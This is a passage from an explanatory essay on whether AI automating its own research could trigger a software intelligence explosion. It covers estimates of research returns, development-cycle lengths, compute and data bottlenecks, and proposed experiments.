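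The first 17-month estimate also relies on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. But λ is supposed to account for researchers duplicating each other's work, so it shouldn't exceed 1, and Tadepalli's version of the equation doesn't allow it to. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and reaching ten times the original pace takes about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which are harder to estimate.

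The example could also be too slow, because it starts from today's pace. As Aschenbrenner argues, a huge automated workforce might immediately raise that pace. Forethought suggests software might then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, every later one would shrink in proportion, and all nine would take less than four months.

A jump of this kind would matter even if progress then faded. Forethought gives an example where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, compared with 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r is 3. Even with an r of 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better within ten months, which is about three years of progress at the lower historical rate of 3x a year. So progress cannot keep accelerating on its own after full automation if r is below 1, but several years of progress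 could still happen within one year.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The standard equation describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also applies while people still do part of it. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

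- the return to research, meaning how much software improves when research effort grows;
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the extra capability that comes from better software.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and the main research inputs have each grown about 3x a year. With that value, a tenfold gain in software efficiency must increase research effort about tenfold. A tenfold gain in effective compute has added roughly 15 points to the index, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would meet the condition if adopting the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

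Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

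The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their own speed-up, and engineering is only one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point.

But the 15% threshold may be too high as well. If software efficiency has grown 10x a year, as Ho estimates, and research inputs have grown 3x, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. On the other hand, research inputs may also be growing faster than 3x. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but uncertainty about either number could reverse it.

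The gain per point also appears to be rising, though an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If productivity had risen from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, even though the overall average was still 9%. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence of an increase and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

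Crossing this threshold might bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the cost of that process to nothing, overall efficiency would only double. Some techniques can also yield only limited gains. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast.

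Some experimental evidence suggests that gains can run out early. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR tested how well AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had mostly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

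A LessWrong post, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, doubts that experiments in the next year or two can settle the question. It argues that systems able to do only part of the research will run out of easy gains, even if later systems able to do all of it would not. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the NanoGPT result. It also means the most useful evidence may arrive only once automation is nearly complete.

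### Several loops at once

Other feedback loops can help the software loop pass the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of linked feedback loops, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. For example, more capable AI brings in money, which companies spend on chips and data to improve AI further.

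Two weak feedback loops can combine to sustain acceleration. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Either loop would fade alone, because 0.8 is less than 1. But when both technologies improve by 1%, research on each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for both to accelerate. For more than two technologies with unequal effects, the same test uses a matrix of how much each technology speeds up research on itself and on the others. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

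By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, the software loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration by itself (9% out of 15%). Loops that run through revenue, chips and data would have to supply the rest. They could, but more slowly, because companies have to raise money and build factories and data centres. The result might be self-sustaining acceleration over several years, but not a software intelligence explosion.

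Linked loops could also help AI progress accelerate when some tasks are hard to automate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found, according to Chan and colleagues, that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle lead to explosive growth despite such tasks. The result is theoretical, and there is little data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow research.

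### Is sustained growth an unsupported assumption?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumption that improvements would keep accelerating until AI is far more intelligent than people. His main targets are Chalmers's 2010 paper and *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

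Thorstad's case against Bostrom concerns recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how strongly a system resists improvement. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom suggests that machine intelligence has been doubling every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance falls proportionally as systems become more powerful. Thorstad replies that fifty years of exponential growth in hardware produced much slower growth in intelligence, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising.

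Thorstad is right that Bostrom assumes too much, but an explosion does not require an assumption that strong. Bostrom's version of recalcitrance corresponds to β = 0 in the standard equation, meaning that ideas do not get harder to find. After full automation, progress accelerates whenever β is smaller than λ. This can happen even as improvements get harder to find, as long as the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

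The diminishing returns that make intelligence grow slowly compared with hardware do not rule out an acceleration either. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the pattern Thorstad describes, since each additional 15 points takes ten times as much effective compute. But if software efficiency began to grow ten times faster, the index would also rise ten times faster, provided that relationship held. However, a benchmark index is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and Thorstad could reasonably deny that a steady rise in scores reflects a steady rise in intelligence.

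Another reply draws on *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which concludes that unexpectedly hard research is "very unlikely" to prevent explosive economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the economy could grow explosively even without faster technological progress, because cheap computation would let companies keep adding AI workers. This is a good answer to a sceptic about economic growth, but it does little to support a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen without a growing supply of chips.

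Some sceptics go further than Thorstad. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses an example like Chalmers's, in which each gain is half the last and intelligence levels off. With r below 1 but above 0, progress would slow down, but software quality would still rise without limit. The total gain would be bounded only if r fell to 0. That must happen eventually, because physics limits what any fixed set of chips can do, but Walsh's example does not show that the limit is close.

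The best answer to Thorstad's objection is the estimates of r, most of which appeared after his paper. They replace a philosophical assumption with a quantity researchers can measure, and several central values are above 1. But the intervals are wide and the figures come from a time when computing power was growing quickly, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2024 but not refuted.

Showing that r would stay above 1 for long enough is even harder. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models improved by about five orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, but the supply of chips was growing throughout that period.

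## Why progress comes in steps, and how short the steps could become

AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to design, train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. The standard growth equation leaves out these delays and treats software as improving continuously, as if each new idea immediately made every AI researcher better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, examines how the delays change the equation's results.

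Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are usually too short to hear, and a smooth equation describes the feedback well enough. But a step in AI research can last months or years, which can make a smooth equation badly misleading.

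### Generation time and doubling time

Generation time is the time between one AI system and the better one it helps produce. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each generation improves on the last.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months. The first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second is four times as good as the first, and the third is 16 times as good as the second. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, while the generation time stays at six months. Capability is still finite at any date, because the company has finished only a limited number of models by then, each better than the last by a finite amount. A graph of the doubling times could wrongly seem to show capability becoming infinite by some fixed date.

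### How fast the steps must shrink

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and capability must grow without bound over those generations.

Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time only if they shorten quickly enough. Suppose successive cycles take 12 months, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on. The first ten cycles take 35 months, the first thousand take about seven and a half years, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the cycles instead take 12 months, then a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth of that, and so on, infinitely many fit into 20 months.

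The condition on capability is much easier to meet, because each gain can be smaller than the last as long as the gains add up without limit. But even enormous gains cannot make up for cycles that shrink too slowly.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec modelled computers that produce the knowledge needed to improve computers. Growth was exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but reached infinity in finite time if it rose with the square of knowledge. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) describes a case in between, where the pace of improvement is roughly proportional to capability multiplied by its logarithm. Growth is then faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Only a narrow range of smooth equations behave like this, but Ord regards this behaviour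 as the normal form of accelerating growth once the steps have a minimum length.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which improvements speed up research only after a delay. The model uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to describe how strongly a small extra improvement carries over from one development cycle to the next. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by at most 20% every six months. Adding researchers brings growth closer to that limit, but exceeding it requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback. Early on, the effect may be too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress.

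Ord also warns that estimates of returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity, because that depends on everything that happens later. This matters less for an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, which does not require infinite growth. A measure of AI progress could also reach infinity without intelligence being unlimited. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them, even if it can do only one kind of task.

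### What a minimum step does to Solomonoff's example

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described steps that shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In Ord's simplified version, AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those same computers. Each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's later example, and all the doublings fit into four years.

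Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had used less dramatic numbers. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once AI had doubled the research capacity of the field. His equations reached infinity after 4.6 to 21.5 years, depending on how much people spent on AI researchers. He took this as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted instead that the scientific community would become at least 100 times larger in about 11 years.

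Now suppose that no step in the simplified version can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months. The fifth also takes three months, so after four years computers are 32 times faster, rather than infinitely fast. From then on their speed rises 16-fold a year, and by the end of the tenth year they are more than 500 million times faster than at the start.

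### The growth model with a one-month minimum

The same change can be made to the example from Chan and colleagues in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. If each cycle brings exactly one doubling and no cycle can take less than a month, the first six doublings are unaffected, because the sixth still takes 1.1 months. From the seventh onwards, every doubling takes a month.

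| Doublings | Rise in software quality | Months with no minimum | Months with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64x | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 512x | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| 18 | 260,000x | 18.6 | 27.1 |
| 27 | 130 million x | 18.7 | 36.1 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 18.8 | Never |

The minimum adds only about a month to the first nine doublings, but it makes the next nine take nine months instead of six weeks. It also limits progress to four and a half times its starting rate, so progress never reaches the tenfold speed-up that occurs within 17 months in the original example.

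That cap depends heavily on assuming one doubling per cycle. If r stays above 1, a growing automated workforce should achieve more each month, and a single cycle could bring two doublings, then three or more. Progress would then keep accelerating in larger and larger monthly jumps, because a minimum generation time limits how often AI systems can build on one another's work but not how much they can achieve each time.

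### How long the cycles are

AI research contains loops of very different lengths. The shortest involve scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds. Post-training takes longer but has usually been much shorter than pre-training, and a full training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Ord estimates that inventing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

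The fastest loops cannot drive an explosion by themselves if they soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks an unchanged model that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding would make some gains and then stall. Getting much further requires improving the model itself, which brings back the slower parts of the process.

Epoch AI found in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend, training runs would reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model.

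That limit depends on how quickly technology improves. Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months assumes that software efficiency grows 3x a year and that the computation chips provide per dollar grows 1.35x a year. If software progress were ten times faster, the same trade-off would favour runs of about one month. Long training runs are therefore partly a choice suited to today's pace, and companies would have a strong reason to shorten them during an explosion.

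Aschenbrenner suggests that AI companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In an example from Forethought's Eth and Davidson, researchers make a two-month training process 30 times more efficient. The company uses a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. A company could also skip full retraining for a while by improving an existing model through post-training, better prompts and scaffolding, or direct changes to parts of the model. It is unclear how far these methods can go.

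Tom Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His central guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If an AI company also has to halve its training time, it needs a sixth doubling to make the shorter runs possible, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company would need two, so retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios.

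The delay is much larger if automation arrives while training runs are still long. In one of Davidson's spreadsheet models, software initially doubles about once a month, and capability goes to infinity after five months if retraining takes no time. This takes ten months if the initial training run is 30 days, and 16 months if it is 100 days. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless companies shorten their training runs beforehand or find large gains that need no retraining. But these models let training time shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely, so their final stages are too fast.

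Training is also only part of the cycle. Burtsev counts the whole delay before an improvement increases research capability, including the time needed to evaluate and deploy a new system. Those steps may not speed up when training does. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs as one possible limit on long-term growth. A company could save time by testing less carefully, but it would risk handing its research to a faulty system.

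There is little public evidence on how long the whole cycle takes inside AI companies or whether it is getting shorter. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning used in post-training. Governments could then tell whether faster progress came from shorter cycles or from larger gains in each one, which they cannot tell from benchmark scores alone.

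### Four phases

If cycles have a minimum length, Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and progress accelerates. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Eventually capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

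The period of fast, steady growth depends on each cycle improving capability by about the same percentage, which Ord finds "quite plausible" but does not prove. The period could also be short. Five orders of magnitude of software progress take about 17 doublings. At one doubling per cycle, that is more than four years if cycles take three months, but only 17 weeks if they take a week. Knowing that cycles have a minimum length therefore helps little in estimating how much time people would have, unless somebody can also estimate that length.

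In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI-driven research probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, although he considers one credible. He also stresses in his paper that a steady tenfold speed-up would be enough to make progress dangerous, even if it didn't keep accelerating. The theorem doesn't rule out either an explosion or a dangerous steady speed-up.

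### Larger jumps between models

If cycles cannot get shorter, faster progress has to come from larger gains from each model to the next. The pace of progress and the time between models determine the size of those gains. The figures below use the same starting pace as before, one doubling of software quality every 4.5 months.

| Pace of software progress | Time between models | Improvement in each new model |
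|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | Three months | 1.6x |
| Ten times faster | Three months | 100x |
| Ten times faster | One month | 4.7x |
| Ten times faster | Nine days | 1.6x |

A hundredfold improvement is two orders of magnitude, or about two-thirds of the gap in effective compute that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put between GPT-3 and GPT-4. With three-month cycles, a jump of that size would happen four times a year. One company's lead over another would also grow. A company three months ahead of a rival would have software about 1.6 times better at the starting pace, but 100 times better if both were progressing ten times faster.

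Ord argues that larger jumps would remove any chance for society to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate ability. This is somewhat overstated, because companies also produce partly trained versions and smaller updates between major models. But those versions might never leave the company, so a problem that would have appeared in a moderately capable system could first appear in a far more capable one. Shorter cycles would bring back the intermediate systems but leave people little time to study them. With nine-day cycles, each model would differ from the last by no more than models released three months apart do at the starting pace, but people would have only nine days to study it before the next one arrived.

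## What could slow it down: compute, data and tasks AI cannot do

The standard growth equation has a single input, research effort, but AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on and, for now, people to do the tasks that AI can't. If any of these is scarce enough, the automated workforce could grow enormously without speeding up progress much.

### A thousand times more labour on the same chips

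Suppose a company's AI workforce grows a thousandfold while its stock of chips for testing ideas, all already in use, stays fixed. If every useful idea needs one experiment of a certain size, the company can still run only as many experiments as before, and progress doesn't speed up at all. Labour and chips are then perfect complements, like left and right shoes. But if careful thought can replace an experiment, extra labour makes up for the shortage of chips, and the two are substitutes.

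Economists describe the range between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At 0 the inputs are perfect complements. At any value below 1, progress has a ceiling that no amount of extra labour can lift. A common formula for combining two equally important inputs is:

pace = [½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Setting chips to 1 and labour to 1,000 gives these results:

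| σ | Pace with 1,000x the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 32x | None |
| 2.58 | 330x | None |

Epoch AI once used a value of about 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson answers that argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2x and 100x. Most of these estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula on a thousandfold change.

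Davidson also thinks AI research has more ways to save on capital than a factory does. Researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failures early, and they would be getting smarter and faster. He finds any ceiling below 10x implausible, and his best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, he expects the shortage of chips to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Judging by the table, it would matter sooner, because a thousandfold increase in labour brings a 10x speed-up if σ is 0.83 and 32x if it is 1. Even a 10x speed-up, though, would be enough for Aschenbrenner's argument.

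These results also assume that labour and chips start out equally important. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training a model. If chips have two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 drops from 32x to less than 8x.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, companies buy more of it per employee, and the size of that response shows how easily one input replaces the other.

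Their first model counts raw compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes.

The second model counts near-frontier experiments, which grow in step with the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that staff could not replace the experiments. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and staff are perfect complements.

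If σ is above 1, fully automated progress still accelerates when the returns to research, r, exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion on its own.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but r has to be higher to make up for the fixed number of chips. It must exceed 2 if labour and compute have equal weight, and 3 if labour has a third of the weight. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all below 2, so they would be too low in either case.

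Neither estimate of σ is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second model can't show what happens when it does. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is also less robust than they suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is low enough to put a ceiling on progress.

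### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The two models differ on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs to stay useful. If they do, more efficient software alone won't let a company with a fixed stock of chips run more near-frontier experiments, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Epoch AI's Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many software changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, and that further research could plausibly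 improve these predictions.

Davidson points out that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, but it is less decisive than it looks, because the growth of training runs may have produced some of that software progress.

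AI companies value experiments. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and the rest for the final training of released models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing fleet, even counting the chips that served customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) presents new evidence from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

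"Experiments" here includes tests of new ideas, synthetic data, and models that a company never releases. The spending shows that experiments are worth buying at today's prices and with today's staff, but not whether millions of automated researchers could learn as much from fewer experiments.

### Software gains that need large training runs

Chips could limit progress even if experiments required none, because some software improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and his co-authors removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Most improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch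 to the transformer, made training about 8 times more efficient, although their separate gains multiply to 22.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage was about 8x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers alone improved efficiency by 352x. A better balance between model size and training data added another 3.7x. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the experiments and other published estimates can explain. In small training runs, all the gains together may have come to only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

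Software can seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. If a company trains the same kind of transformer with more compute every year, the transformer's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because its advantage grows with scale. If training runs stopped growing, that part of software progress would stop too.

However, a fixed stock of chips could still be large. If automated researchers found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, a company could use it in a full-sized training run and get the whole benefit at that scale. Such a design would be hard to find, because it might look ordinary, or even worse than existing ones, in small tests. Gundlach's results give some reason for optimism. The transformer's growing advantage was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current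 standards, though his team knew in advance which design to look at.

Ho takes these results seriously but criticises the study for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also leave out better data, post-training and everything invented since 2023. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

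Ho and Davidson disagree about how much compute will limit software progress, but their forecasts are not far apart. Ho expects a strong bottleneck and gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson expects a weaker one and gives 10–40%. On either forecast, Aschenbrenner's outcome is a serious possibility, though not the most likely one. Both forecasts predate the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026.

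### Data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, as Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Companies have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and synthetic text. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error. If Millidge is right, better algorithms alone may not be enough to sustain progress.

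Chan and colleagues expect that, after 2028, new internet data will arrive too slowly to sustain progress even at today's pace. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that already outperform them. In mathematics and programming, models can avoid both problems by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research works the same way, since an agent can change training code, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. In biology and many other fields, useful feedback may require physical experiments, which are slower and more expensive.

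A shortage of data might make an intelligence explosion narrower without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while most of its other abilities improve slowly. That narrow progress is enough to sustain the feedback loop, at least until it runs into problems that require broader judgement. They also think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, whereas AI systems could help design a continuing supply of practice environments. It is still unclear how much of what models learn in those environments carries over to messier work.

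### When people still do a tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI then makes 90% of the work instantaneous. People still need one month for the rest, so the project goes ten times faster. Making the AI smarter or running more copies won't shorten that month unless the AI can take over or speed up some of the remaining work.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific research. If AI makes a share f of the work S times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times as fast. For example, making 40% of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole job by only about 65%.

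The limit on research speed rises quickly as people do less of the work. If AI takes over half of the remaining month in the first example, research goes 20 times faster than it originally did. If people's share falls to 1%, it goes 100 times faster. Automating the last few tasks can therefore speed up research as much as automating all the earlier ones. If people's share stayed at 10%, research could never go more than 10 times faster, but if their share halved every four months, it would go 80 times faster within a year.

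Whether hard-to-automate tasks prevent an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies two other things to measure, AI's productivity at the tasks it performs and the strength of the bottlenecks.

AI is improving at research judgement, a task that could plausibly stay with people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This doesn't show that research judgement will soon stop being a bottleneck, because choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good research programme for the next year.

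### Growth spurts

Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, the first doubling of that process's efficiency makes training 33% more efficient overall. The next three doublings add 20%, 11% and 6%. The gains shrink because the improved process accounts for less and less of the remaining cost, even though the automated research may be going as well as ever. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve the other process.

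AI is likely to help most with research whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help more with making models run efficiently, which can be tested quickly, than with designing new architectures, which may take a large training run to test convincingly. A few months of very fast progress would therefore be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless the work that is harder to test were speeding up too.

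### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips and every task automated, a million AI researchers might not be able to work usefully at the same time. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers always raises the pace of progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) rejects that assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test one round of improvements before starting the next. AI training also includes sequences of calculations in which each step has to wait for the one before. With more chips, a company can run more of these sequences at once, but each takes as long as before.

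Trammell calls the missing ingredient parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. If this technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely, even if r is above 1.

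AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, so his argument casts more doubt on forecasts of its timing than on the idea itself.

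### Chips, power and money

AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can, so assuming a fixed stock is a simplification. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Even if extra labour cannot make up for a lack of near-frontier experiments, a company that triples its chips can still triple its pace of progress, provided it doesn't also triple the size of its training runs.

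Spending on compute can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If that amount tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029 and $4 trillion in 2030. Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. Cunningham and colleagues add that electricity could run short, and that the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for continued investment. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

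These limits are more likely to delay a software explosion than to stop one already under way. If growth in training compute slows before AI can do a researcher's whole job, the software gains that depend on scale will slow too, and full automation will arrive later. If automation comes first, companies will enter the explosion with far more chips than they have now.

### Experiments that could settle the compute dispute

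Company records can't easily show whether labour can replace compute, because staff, chips and training runs have all grown together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but less so with AI agents in place of people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

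AI agents would also allow a much wider test, because a company can't hire a thousand times more people for a week but might be able to run a thousand times more agents on a small problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for the same length of time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, without confusing that effect with the problem getting harder over time.

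A separate experiment could test whether small trials are enough to find ideas that work at full size. A company could restrict some teams to experiments a hundredth the size of a full training run, and others to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth, then try each team's best ideas at full size. The results would favour Whitfill and Wu's first model if ideas from the smallest experiments worked about as well as the rest, and their second if most of those ideas failed. Only a few companies have enough chips for the full-sized trials, so others would learn the results only if those companies published them.

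## How many orders of magnitude are available, and what they would produce

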